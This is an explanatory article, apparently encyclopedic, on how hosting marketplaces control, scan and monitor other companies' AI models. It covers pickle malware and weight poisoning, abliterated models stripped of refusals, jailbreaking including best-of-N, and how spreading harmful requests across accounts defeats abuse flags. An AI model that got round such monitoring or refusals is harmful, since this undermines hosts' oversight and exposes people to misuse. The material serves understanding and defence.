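# Responsibilities of marketplaces that host other companies' AI models

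## What is a model-hosting marketplace, and who controls what in one?

A model-hosting marketplace is an online service that offers artificial intelligence (AI) models made by other companies or individuals. Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Foundry offer such models on cloud computers and charge for their use. Hugging Face and Civitai store model files that anyone can download, and OpenRouter forwards each request to one of many companies that run models. The host is the company that runs the marketplace. The developer is the company or person that trained or modified the model, and the customer is the business or person that uses the model through the host, often to build a product for end users.

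A host might decline to list a harmful model, watch for misuse, or withdraw a model after something goes wrong. Whether it should take these steps is a matter of law and policy, but its ability to take them depends on where the model runs and who operates it. Both vary between hosts, and sometimes between models in the same catalogue.

Model marketplaces grew out of sites where programmers shared code. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) traces their history from SourceForge, which opened in 1999, through GitHub in 2008 to Algorithmia, a Seattle company founded in 2013. Algorithmia let developers upload working algorithms and took a fee each time a customer used one. Press coverage in 2018 reported that it had more than 4,500 algorithms, a very small number by present standards. Gorwa and Veale class model marketplaces as a new form of user-generated content platform,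 complicated by the fact that a model can reproduce material from its training data, as a stored document would, but is also a tool that people can use in ways its developer never planned.

### Weights, inference and fine-tuning

An AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, often billions of them. The developer sets the weights through training, in which a program runs the model on a very large number of examples, measures the error in each prediction, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The trained weights are stored in files, which a person can copy like any other files.

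Inference means running the trained model to answer a request. With a language model, the software first splits the request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then uses the model's weights to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Microsoft describes models as "just software" running on virtual machines (rented shares of a physical computer). Customers reach the models through an API, an interface that one program uses to send requests to another.

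The calculation uses the text of the request, so whoever operates the machine can normally access that text. According to Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*, models are stateless, meaning they store neither prompts (the text that goes in) nor outputs. Any log of the exchange comes from a system that someone built around the model.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and it costs far less than training from scratch. In 2022 the machine learning researcher Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J, a freely available language model, on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful 4chan board. The resulting model, which he called GPT-4chan, produced text resembling the board's posts. People also make "abliterated" models, which are altered so that they no longer refuse harmful requests.

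Such changes are easiest when a model has open weights, which anyone can download. Developers of closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude, share the weights only with companies they work with, and everyone else sends requests through an API.

### Three kinds of host

A managed catalogue is a cloud service that offers selected models on company servers. The customer opens an account, picks a model, accepts the terms and receives an address where its software can send requests. One example is Microsoft Foundry, which Microsoft claimed in November 2025 had the widest selection of models of any cloud. A year later, Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* listed 18 versions of Claude. Amazon Bedrock, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), is a comparable service.

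An open repository lets anyone upload model files for others to download. Hugging Face is the leading example. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), put its size at more than 18 million users, 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. Staff cannot examine that many models the way a cloud company can examine a chosen list. Hugging Face also has Spaces, web pages where visitors can run a model in the browser without downloading anything.

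Huang gave those figures on September 3, 2026, when he announced that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. He promised that the site would stay open to models from every developer and that users would not need Nvidia's chips. Nvidia is also the site's largest contributor of open models and data, with more than 500 models, so after the purchase Hugging Face would apply its rules to its own parent company. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, relayed an account from two unnamed people that US Justice Department officials were asking whether Nvidia would gain control of a basic distribution point for AI and could use it against rivals.

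As of December 4, 2026, the purchase still needed clearance from regulators, and the companies aimed to complete it in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

A router passes a customer's request on to one of several hosts, choosing by price, speed or availability. The customer needs only one account and gets one bill. In September 2026 OpenRouter advertised more than 500 models from over 80 providers, and more than 10 million users. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports that the company's traffic grew from 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 to 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026. By November, agents, which are programs that call a model again and again to carry out a task, accounted for 79% of tokens, up from 19% a year before.

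One model can reach the public by several of these routes. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b is available on Amazon Bedrock and through a smaller host called Tinfoil. Anyone with suitable hardware can also download it and run it themselves.

### The path of a request

Suppose an online store builds its help chatbot on a model from a managed catalogue, and a shopper types in a question. The shopper is the end user and the store is the customer. The store's software receives the question first and usually adds instructions, and perhaps passages from the store's records, before sending it all on. At this point the store can read everything, drop the question, or switch to another model. It is also the only company in the chain likely to know who the shopper is.

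If the store uses a router, the bundle goes there next. OpenRouter stated in December 2026 that it screens requests in transit for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), even when the customer has arranged for nobody to keep the text. It otherwise stores prompts and answers only in limited cases, such as when the customer opts in. A router can also refuse to serve a customer or drop a model from its list. It cannot turn the model off, because other companies own the machines, and those companies apply their own rules. OpenRouter lets customers exclude providers whose data policies they dislike.

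The host then checks that the request comes from a valid account. In Foundry, a filter may screen the prompt for harmful content before the model receives it, and screen the output on the way back. The model's answer returns to the shopper along the same path. At this stage, the host can stop a single exchange, cut off the store's account, or withdraw the model from all the host's customers.

How much a host sees is partly its own choice. A classifier (a program that sorts text or images into categories) can scan a request without any employee reading it. By default, AWS does not let its operators see customers' text, with exceptions for abuse detection that vary by model. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, as of October 2026, the service may block a request if it detects apparent child sexual abuse material in an image, and AWS may suspend a customer who breaks the terms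 or ignores its inquiries. Tinfoil limits its own access further by running models inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of the processor that the machine's operator cannot look into. DuckDuckGo, which offers Tinfoil's models in its chat service, says that Tinfoil can see neither prompts nor responses. A host built this way can still shut down a model or close an account, but it cannot judge individual requests by their text.

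The developer may have no part in handling the shopper's question. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that AWS runs each developer's models in dedicated accounts that the developer cannot enter. A developer in that position cannot see the question and has no direct control over those machines, so it depends on AWS to notice misuse and act on it.

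However, company policy can loosen that separation. In June 2026 AWS documented a setting that let it share customers' text with developers, and customers had to turn it on to use some models. By October AWS said that the text it retained for abuse detection did not go to outside developers.

### Who runs the models in Microsoft Foundry

Microsoft Foundry's catalogue includes models run by quite different operators. For many models from outside developers, Microsoft provides the machines and runs the service. According to its documentation for the older Foundry portal, as of June 2026, Microsoft processes the prompts and outputs for models that customers pay for by the token, and does not share them with the developer. It may give the developer the customer's contact details and volume of use. Microsoft also runs the OpenAI models in Foundry. These belong to a group it calls Azure Direct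 Models, which it monitors for uses that break the product terms.

A customer can instead place a model's weights on virtual machines reserved for its own use. The customer manages those machines, although they are in Microsoft's data centres.

Control over Claude is divided differently again. Microsoft lists it, checks the customer's identity, controls access and sends the bill, but Anthropic operates the inference, as Microsoft confirmed in June 2026. Tech Wire Asia (2026), citing Microsoft's documentation, reports that Anthropic is also the seller. Anthropic has both roles under either hosting option. Under "Hosted on Anthropic", the model runs on Anthropic's infrastructure. Under "Hosted on Azure", it runs on Microsoft's infrastructure but Anthropic still operates it, so the label is a poor guide to who is in charge of the model. In late November 2026, only seven of the 18 Claude versions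 were available under "Hosted on Azure", and the newest, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, were not among them.

As a result, the developer takes over several safety controls. Anthropic's systems flag suspect content in Foundry, and Anthropic reviews it. Anthropic also sets the retirement dates for old versions. Microsoft stated in May 2026 that Anthropic alone decided who could access Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model that Anthropic offered mainly for defensive cybersecurity. Microsoft could presumably still remove Claude from its catalogue or close a customer's Azure account. Customers can keep their own logs, and Anthropic recommends keeping at least 30 days' worth.

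On Bedrock, by contrast, AWS runs Claude, and for two versions, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, its own staff may review the traffic that classifiers flag. A rule requiring "the host" to review suspicious use would fit AWS well enough. But it would also require Microsoft to review the use of a model it does not operate, even though Anthropic already does that review.

Some customers decide whether to use a model based on who operates it. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* collected complaints from European technology staff in July 2026, including one from a consultant who reported that a large Dutch bank refused to use Claude through Foundry. Their main worry was where Anthropic might process their data. Others found OpenAI's models easier to get approved because Microsoft ran them. These are social media comments, so they don't show how common such refusals are.

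### What changes when someone downloads the weights

In a managed catalogue, customers can alter a model without removing it from the host's control. When a customer fine-tunes a model on Bedrock, AWS creates a private copy for that customer. Microsoft bars customers from downloading the models they fine-tune through its pay-by-token service. In both cases, the altered weights stay on the cloud company's machines, where the company can still disable them.

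Downloading removes that possibility. Anyone who downloads the model can run it on a private computer, fine-tune it, rename it or pass it on without sending any requests to the repository. Microsoft's catalogue also includes downloadable models, and Microsoft makes customers responsible for how those models handle data.

GPT-4chan involved both situations at once. Kilcher had uploaded it to Hugging Face, where visitors could download the model or try it in an online demo. Three days later the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, offered to leave the model up if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the demo and the one-click deployment. Staff eventually blocked all access, according to Gorwa and Veale. This closed the demo and prevented new downloads from the site, but it did not affect copies that people had already saved. Hugging Face also could not stop the chatbot that Kilcher had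 released on 4chan, which posted more than 30,000 messages. Kilcher ran it and shut it off himself.

The demo is the part of a repository most like a managed catalogue, because the model runs on the site's computers and the site can stop it. Visitors without technical skill may have no other way to use the model, so closing the demo can limit access even when the files remain in circulation. It does little to stop someone who knows how to run the files.

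The table shows what each arrangement technically allows a host to do. It does not cover whether a given company does these things or has promised its customers not to.

| Arrangement | Refuse listing | See traffic | Block a request | Suspend an account | Recall copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed catalogue, host runs the model | Yes | Yes, unless the system is sealed against the operator | Yes, but not by content if sealed | Yes | Yes, if the weights stay on its servers |
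| Managed catalogue, developer runs the model | Yes | In part; the developer sees more | Mainly the developer | Yes | The developer controls the weights |
| Open repository, model runs on the site | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Can stop the demo only |
| Open repository, user downloads the model | Yes | No | No | Yes, but saved copies still work | No |
| Router | Yes, but other hosts may still offer the model | Yes, in transit | Yes | Yes | No, it holds no weights |

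Even a "yes" in the table matters less when a model is available elsewhere. AWS can block a customer from using gpt-oss-120b on Bedrock, but the customer can open an account with another host or download the weights. A closed model has fewer alternative sources, and its developer can influence most of them. In September 2026, OpenRouter's home page showed three possible destinations for Claude Opus 5 requests: Google, Amazon Bedrock and Anthropic itself. A customer refused by all three could not download the weights instead.

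## What do hosts check before they offer a model?

Before offering a model, a host can check whether its files are safe to open and how the model behaves when it runs. Security software can search the files for malicious code, and testers can send the model dangerous requests and record how often it complies. Passing one check is little evidence that a model will pass the other. For example, an abliterated model, which has been altered to stop refusing requests, can come in files that contain no malicious code. Microsoft's and Hugging Face's published accounts of their checks deal mostly with the files.

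### How a model file can carry malicious code

To share a model, a developer must save it to a file. Some file formats hold only numbers, while others also hold instructions for rebuilding the model, which the user's computer carries out when it loads the file. Pickle, a format from the programming language Python, can hold such instructions. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes it as the default format for weights in PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models, and warns that loading a pickle file can run arbitrary code.

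An attacker can therefore add an instruction unrelated to the model. When the victim loads the file, the instruction runs with the same access as the victim's program. It might copy passwords or open a reverse shell, a connection that lets the attacker run commands on the victim's machine.

Hugging Face developed safetensors, a format that stores only weights, to avoid this problem, but many people still use pickle. *PickleBall* (Kellas et al., 2025) tracked the formats of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, a sample that grew from 2,296 to 16,661 over about two years. Kellas and colleagues expected pickle models to remain a risk for the next few years.

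Some models also come with separate Python files, because a new design may need code that standard software lacks. The user has to permit this code to run, often through a setting called trust_remote_code. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 45,000 repositories containing such code on five sites. Semgrep, one of the tools used, flagged 4.6% of those on Hugging Face, mainly for unsafe ways of loading files. An attacker could exploit these weaknesses, but most probably come from careless programming.

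An attacker can also leave the code alone and train a hidden behaviour into the model's weights, which is called model poisoning. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats this as subtler than malware. An ordinary malware scanner would not flag a poisoned model, because the model's files contain no malicious code.

### What Microsoft scans

In March 2025 Microsoft described four scans that it runs on its "highest-visibility" models before releasing them. The scans look for malware, security flaws, backdoors, and signs that someone has tampered with the model's layers or weights. The backdoor scan checks for unauthorized code execution and network calls, among other things. Microsoft did not present it as a search for harmful behaviour trained into the weights. The page describing each model, called its model card, shows customers whether Microsoft has scanned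 the model.

Because the scans come before release, a bad result could keep a model out of the catalogue. But Microsoft did not say what result would do so, or how it decides which models are visible enough to scan. It described the practice in a blog post and did not commit to continuing it.

Other posts leave it unclear which models are scanned. Hiep Dang, an executive at the security company HiddenLayer, co-wrote one for Microsoft's community site. It describes HiddenLayer's scanner as checking open models before they join Microsoft's curated collection, without mentioning whether this depends on a model's visibility. But in February 2026 Microsoft still described its malware scanning as being for high-visibility models. A customer choosing a little-known model may want to check its card for the scan label.

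Microsoft also warned that no scan can detect every malicious action. It advised customers to base their trust in a model mainly on their trust in its developer, and to treat the host's assurance as a supplement.

### DeepSeek R1 on Azure

Microsoft's handling of DeepSeek R1 shows how much a host may disclose about a prominent model. On January 29, 2025, Microsoft added R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to its catalogue, which was then called Azure AI Foundry and already held more than 1,800 models. Microsoft announced in *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry* that R1 had "undergone rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations". Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Microsoft said the tests included automated assessments of the model's behaviour and extensive security reviews.

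Microsoft included no results in the announcement and did not disclose how many dangerous requests it had tried or how often R1 had complied. In its March post, it added detail only about security, saying that its experts had examined the source code and red teams had probed the system before release. Model cards had no label for this deeper review, and Microsoft explained that it had wanted to finish scanning such a prominent model without waiting for a label.

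Microsoft reported testing R1's behaviour before listing it, but customers could not learn from these posts how R1 had performed or how bad a result would have led Microsoft to refuse it. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the listing depended on the tests or Microsoft had already decided to offer the model.

Microsoft also relied on a content filter outside the model, which was on by default for R1, though customers could opt out. The same announcement promised distilled versions of R1, which are smaller models trained to imitate it. Customers would be able to run these locally on their own Copilot+ PCs, where Azure's filter cannot screen prompts.

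Microsoft left much of the remaining work to customers. About two weeks after the listing, it published guidance on securing applications built with R1, covering threat protection, compliance and data security. In March it advised customers to test any model as part of their complete system, because models differ in quality and behaviour.

### What Hugging Face scans

Hugging Face scans files only after a user has uploaded them. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the site runs every file through ClamAV, an antivirus program, each time a user saves a change to a repository. The file has no safety badge until the scan finishes, which can take a few minutes.

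The site has several other scanners. PickleScan looks for dangerous functions that a pickle file would call, and TruffleHog looks for passwords and other secrets that developers have accidentally left in the files. The security companies Protect AI and JFrog supply further scans. Hugging Face also gives verified badges to organizations. Siddiq and colleagues point out that these badges confirm an organization's identity but do not mean that anyone has audited its models.

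If a scan finds an unsafe file, Hugging Face warns users and advises the repository's owner to remove the file. Its documentation does not describe an automatic block. *SafePickle* (2026) likewise describes a system in which users see the scan results and decide for themselves whether to trust the file. By contrast, Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* lists automatic threat blocking as a feature for customers of Guardian, the company's own scanning product.

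One argument for warning users about suspicious files instead of blocking them all is that blocking would also remove many harmless files. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog notes that code inside model weights is not always malicious. JFrog's scanner therefore tries to determine what the code would do, instead of flagging every file that contains code as malicious.

Siddiq and colleagues compared the official documentation of five sites and found automated malware scanning only at Hugging Face. They found none documented for ModelScope, OpenCSG or PyTorch Hub. At OpenMMLab, maintainers review every contribution before accepting it, so a reviewer can stop a listing. But OpenMMLab had only 16 repositories in the study, while Hugging Face was adding thousands of models a day. Even so, a tool called Bandit found weaknesses in 12 of the 16 reviewed repositories, most of them minor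 faults in error handling.

### How many infected files reach users

In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) looked for malicious models among recent uploads. They built a scanner called ModelShield, which runs each model on an isolated machine and records its requests to the operating system. For example, a model matches a pattern of theft if it opens a credentials file and then sends about the same amount of data to an outside address. Most scanners instead check the file for functions on a list of dangerous ones, without running it.

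Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models uploaded between March 25 and May 5, 2026. Of these, 105,000 were on Hugging Face, 30,000 on ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle. ModelShield found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 of the models scanned there. Ali and Case classed only two of the 41 as real-world malware.

One of the two contained a reverse shell. It had been on the site for three days and had 108 downloads, and none of Hugging Face's scanners had flagged it. Hugging Face removed it within two days of the researchers' report.

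The researchers then ran four existing scanners on the 41 models:

| Scanner | Malicious models detected, of 41 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 | 29% |
| PickleScan | 23 | 56% |
| Fickling | 33 | 80% |
| ModelAudit | 38 | 93% |

Hugging Face combines PickleScan with other scanners, so 56% is not the detection rate for the whole site. The comparison also favours ModelShield, because the 41 are all models that ModelShield caught. On a separate set of files from earlier research, ModelShield caught only 47 of the 84 malicious files, while PickleScan caught 79. Many of the files that ModelShield missed did only harmless things when they ran, such as printing a message. ModelShield raised no false alarms on the 252 harmless files in the set, while PickleScan raised 16.

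To look for malicious models that ModelShield had missed, Ali and Case also ran all the existing scanners on 10,000 of the models and got 565 warnings. They inspected these by hand and confirmed only eight as malicious. ModelShield had missed three of the eight, so the full sample probably contains more than 41 malicious models. The other 557 warnings were false alarms, which helps explain why a user might learn to ignore scanner warnings.

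An earlier study, *Models Are Codes* (Zhao and colleagues, 2024), found a lower rate. Its three-month scan of a copy of Hugging Face kept by the Chinese company Ant Group identified 91 malicious models, 76 of which used pickle. Ali and Case put the number of models analysed at more than 705,000, which makes the rate roughly one in 7,700. The two rates are hard to compare because the studies used different methods and the earlier one included models published as far back as 2022. Both suggest that infected files are rare but a recurring problem on a site of this size.

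Better scanning looks practical. ModelShield took a median of 12.3 seconds per model, and Ali and Case estimate that one copy could process about 4,850 models a day. They recommend using it alongside scanners that only read files, because each method catches attacks that the other misses.

### Approved customers and gated repositories

A host or developer can also decide that a model is too dangerous for general release and offer it only to approved customers. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos 5, which it launched on June 9, 2026. AWS's *Claude Mythos 5* describes the model as Anthropic's most capable for cybersecurity and the life sciences. AWS limits access because these abilities are dual-use. For example, a model that finds security flaws can help a company fix them or a criminal exploit them.

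On the same day, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. AWS (2026) describes Mythos 5 as the same model without Fable 5's safety classifiers. AWS explained at launch that when a user sends Fable 5 a harmful prompt about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or health, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic could therefore sell most of the model's abilities widely and keep the unrestricted version for a small group.

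Amazon reported that Anthropic approved the customers who could use Mythos 5 through AWS, so the developer made the main decision even though another company hosted the model. Customers also had to turn on AWS's data-sharing setting. AWS offered the model only in its Northern Virginia region and classed it as a preview.

Anthropic sets some of these conditions in *Covered Models*, a published policy for models that it considers a substantial step up in capability and a greater risk if misused. As of June 2026, the list contained Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The policy requires prompts and outputs to be kept for at least 30 days, and it applies wherever the models are available, including on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms. It is firmer than Microsoft's blog post about scanning because it names the models and sets rules for them. But it is the developer's policy. It covers access and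 data handling, and does not require the host to test the model.

Requiring approval doesn't always keep unauthorized users out. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted an earlier version, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected partners, including JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft. Quartz (2026) reported that a small group of users gained access without authorization. Anthropic and the hosts can cut off any such users they discover. In June, Anthropic shut down access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of US export controls. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes their later return.

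Hugging Face lets a model's author make it a "gated model", a weaker form of staged access in which users must request permission before downloading. By default, Hugging Face automatically grants access to any user who agrees to share some personal information. This gives the author a record of who has the model, but it keeps out only people unwilling to identify themselves.

An author who wants to vet users must switch to manual approval and decide on each request. The author can also withdraw access later, as Hugging Face explains. This prevents further downloads but does not affect saved copies.

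### Why a test may not hold at another host

A test done when a model is listed applies to that model in the set-up tested. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but they can respond differently to the same dangerous request because only Fable 5 has the classifiers. An open model can likewise respond differently on two hosts.

A host's content filters are one factor that can change a model's test results. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026), researchers sent a test question about hunting a human to o4-mini, an OpenAI model, through Azure. Azure's content filter blocked the question before the model could answer, and the researchers recorded this as a refusal. That is a reasonable way to score the whole service, but it doesn't show how o4-mini would respond without the filter.

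*Code as a Weapon* (2026) used several models, including gpt-oss-120b, to classify thousands of prompts, many of which asked for malicious code. The company hosting gpt-oss-120b had a filter that rejected 123 of the prompts before they reached the model, including 115 (22%) of the 520 prompts in one set of harmful requests. Someone who used a host with a looser filter, or ran the downloaded weights themselves, would get the model's own response to those prompts.

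Hosts may also alter the model to save money. In quantization, a host stores each weight with less precision, so the model needs less memory and often runs faster. The rounding changes the calculations slightly, and over a long answer those changes can accumulate and produce different text.

In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed a way to detect such changes from outside. They sent the same prompts many times to a host and to a reference copy of the model that they ran themselves, then measured how similar two answers were by counting the positions where both had the same character. Their test calculates A + B − 2C, where A is the average similarity between two reference answers, B between two of the host's answers, and C between one answer from each. If both copies behave identically, the three averages should be about equal and the result close to zero.

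In the summer of 2024, the researchers applied the test to 31 services from nine hosts, each offering one of four Llama models from Meta. Eleven differed from the weights that Meta had published. The researchers allowed for one common form of rounding, so a service failed only if it differed from both the full-precision version and a 16-bit version. All four of Perplexity's services failed, as did three of Amazon Bedrock's four. Microsoft's Azure and Together AI passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI.

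Some differences were large. On one task, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's version about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Only two of the nine hosts had disclosed that they used techniques that could change the output. Gao and colleagues did not measure refusals or harmful answers, so a service that failed the audit was not necessarily less safe. But a safety test of Meta's weights cannot replace a test of that service. Each audit cost less than a dollar, so cost is no obstacle to checking.

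Later research suggests that the problem persisted. *DiFR* (2025) used a different method to compare five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, sending each the same 2,000 prompts. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more from the reference than the other two. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that the hosts had set up the model differently, and cautioned against treating it as a quality ranking.

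Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that hosts of open models in late 2025 differed in speed, the length of text a model would accept, and how they handled errors. The researchers did not measure safety. They work for a company that measures such services.

Unofficial resellers are even less reliable. *KBF* (2026) audited 42 services on 11 platforms that resell access to well-known models, and flagged 12 as inconsistent with the model they advertised. Ten of the 12 claimed to offer Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most expensive models in the audit. Sellers have the most to gain by substituting a cheaper model for these, though the test alone does not prove that they did. A customer who received a substitute would not benefit from any tests that Anthropic or an official host had run on Claude.

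Fine-tuning can make earlier test results out of date even when the customer stays with the same host. In one experiment, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples of code, then had it continue passages from Wikipedia, a task unrelated to the training. They could often detect a change after a single pass through the examples. A business that fine-tunes a model for customer service may therefore alter its behaviour in areas that nobody thought to retest.

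Few of the hosts' published descriptions cover retesting models after they change. Microsoft said in March 2025 that it continued to monitor hosted models for changes that could affect their trustworthiness, but did not specify which changes would lead to a new test.

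## How do hosts watch for misuse of a running model?

A host that runs a model can look for misuse as requests arrive, whereas a test before listing cannot show what customers will do with the model. Companies call this abuse monitoring. Software or people check requests and outputs for breaches of the rules of use. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all do it, but they store different amounts of customers' text and have different rules about who may read it. In 2026 those rules set off a dispute between Anthropic, AWS and their business customers.

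### From a flag to a suspension

Microsoft describes its process in more detail than AWS does. The description covers Azure Direct Models, such as OpenAI's, which Microsoft runs itself. Classifiers check each prompt and output for several categories of harm and assign severity levels. Other software then looks for patterns in the customer's use. According to Microsoft, a customer is more likely to get a high abuse score if the harmful content is frequent and severe, or if the behaviour looks deliberate. One sign of intent is repeated jailbreaking, which means wording requests to get around a model's refusals.

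Microsoft may then sample the customer's exchanges for review. Another AI model normally reviews them, but a Microsoft employee may take over if the automated review is too uncertain or unavailable. Microsoft says employees look up exchanges by request number on secured workstations and need a manager's approval for access. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are located there too.

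If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Microsoft may suspend or end access if the customer does neither, and it may do so without offering that chance when the abuse is severe or repeated. AWS also emails its questions to the address on the account and may suspend customers who don't reply, so a company that never checks that inbox could lose access over a misunderstanding.

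Abuse monitoring is slower than a content filter, which can block an answer before the customer receives it. The model has usually replied by the time an employee reads a flagged exchange, so a suspension can only limit what the customer does next.

Neither company's description gives the number of flags that triggers a warning, perhaps because abusers could then stay just below it. The descriptions also omit how many customers the companies warn or suspend, so outsiders can't easily judge how well the process works.

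### Why rare misuse is hard to find

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose a host handles 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for any host:

- Correct flags: 0.99 × 100 = 99
- False flags: 0.001 × 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000

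Only about one flag in 102 is correct. If each flag took two minutes to check, the host would need about 42 people working eight-hour days to review one day's flags.

The host could make the classifier less sensitive. If it wrongly flagged 0.01% of harmless requests, it would produce only 1,000 false alarms, but it would probably also miss more harmful requests. Or the host could have a second model check the flags, as Microsoft does. If that model kept 95% of the correct flags and 2% of the false ones, about 94 correct flags and 200 false ones would remain, so nearly a third would be correct. This assumes that the two models make different mistakes, but if one wrongly flags a toxicology lecturer's question, the other may well do the same.

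Looking at whole accounts can help more. Suppose the 10 million requests come evenly from 10,000 customers, so each customer gets about one false flag a day. If one customer sends all 100 harmful requests, that account gets about 100 flags and is easy to spot. But if the attacker spreads the requests over 100 accounts, each gets only about two flags, and roughly 2,600 innocent accounts would have at least two by chance. Real traffic is also less even, because a hospital or a cybersecurity company may set off many false alarms in its ordinary work.

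A host could count each account's flagged requests without storing any text. However, the count would miss anything the classifier didn't flag at the time, and an attacker may divide a task into steps that all look harmless. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this as the main reason for keeping prompts and outputs, so that software can analyse many of them together. One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries slight variations of a prompt, perhaps hundreds, until one gets past the model's refusals. Anthropic also mentions espionage and data extortion campaigns, which may become visible only across many requests.

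### What Amazon, Microsoft and Google keep

Many business customers want zero data retention, meaning nobody stores requests or outputs after the model has answered. Customers can choose this setting on Bedrock. If they then call a model that requires storage, AWS blocks the request and returns an error. The setting applies separately in each AWS region, and a customer can set a different rule for a single project.

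Most models on Bedrock do not require human review, and some, including Claude Opus 4.8, can be used with zero retention. AWS may still store and review an image that appears to be CSAM, and may report it. For OpenAI's closed models, AWS keeps only traffic flagged by a classifier, for up to 30 days, and analyses it automatically. Eligible customers can ask AWS not to keep this traffic. AWS exempts OpenAI's open-weight models, such as gpt-oss-120b, from this retention rule. It gives no reason, but stored prompts would be of limited use against someone who can download the same model and run it privately.

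The rules are strictest for Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. For these models, AWS keeps all prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, and its employees may read those that classifiers flag. AWS does not share them with Anthropic.

Microsoft keeps prompts and outputs from the models it runs in Foundry in a separate store for human review, divided by customer. Reviewers can open an exchange only if the system has flagged it or it belongs to a suspicious pattern. OpenAI and the other developers cannot see this data. Microsoft's current data page does not say how long the data is kept, though in early 2025 the limit was 30 days.

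Customers with very sensitive data can apply to Microsoft for "modified abuse monitoring", which turns off the storage and the human review. Some advanced models have stricter conditions for opting out. Automated checks may continue while the model is answering. If they find signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may restrict the customer's access or ask the customer to accept human review again. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human reviewers.

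Claude in Foundry follows Anthropic's rules, because Microsoft does not process the prompts and outputs. For a time, those rules were hard to find. In April 2026, a customer asked on Microsoft's support forum what Anthropic kept and for how long (Meyer, 2026, *Clarification Need*). A Microsoft moderator replied that the public documentation did not specify this, and that customers should not assume Anthropic kept nothing. When Claude became generally available in Foundry, Microsoft announced that customers could get zero data retention from Anthropic. This option does not normally cover the Fable models.

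Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* states that the company may log prompts to its own models to detect abuse. The consultancy IntuitionLabs, quoting Google's documentation, gives a limit of 90 days. Google Cloud turns prompt logging off by default for other developers' models on the platform, including open models.

Google makes an exception for a category it calls "Advanced AI", which includes Claude Fable 5. Google Cloud logs every prompt and response for these models, keeps the logs for up to 30 days, and uses them only to monitor for abuse. Anthropic says the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Customers must accept a safety addendum once per project before using Fable 5.

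| Service and models | What the company stores for abuse monitoring | How long | Who reviews it | Does the developer see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock: Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | All prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days | AWS software, and AWS staff if flagged | No |
| Bedrock: OpenAI's closed models | Flagged traffic | Up to 30 days | AWS software | No |
| Bedrock: Claude Opus 4.8 | Nothing, apart from suspected CSAM | Not applicable | AWS, for suspected CSAM | No |
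| Foundry: models Microsoft runs | Prompts and outputs for human review | No limit given on the current data page | Microsoft software, and Microsoft staff if needed | No |
| Foundry: Claude Fable models | All prompts and outputs | At least 30 days | Anthropic software, and Anthropic staff if flagged | Yes, Anthropic operates the model |
| Google: Gemini models | Prompts logged for suspected abuse | Up to 90 days | Google | Google is the developer |
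| Google: most partner and open models | Nothing by default | Not applicable | No review of stored prompts | No |
| Google: Claude Fable 5 | All prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days | Google's abuse monitoring | Anthropic says the data stays in Google's cloud |

Many large customers are exempt from these standard rules. Google Cloud does not log prompts to its ordinary models for abuse monitoring if the customer has a Google Cloud Master Agreement. Other customers have to apply for an exemption. The master agreement also exempts customers by default from human review of their use of Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), a version whose name suggests looser limits on cybersecurity requests. Google presumably knows these customers better and can hold them responsible more easily, but an intruder who took over one of their accounts would also be exempt.

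### One request on two services

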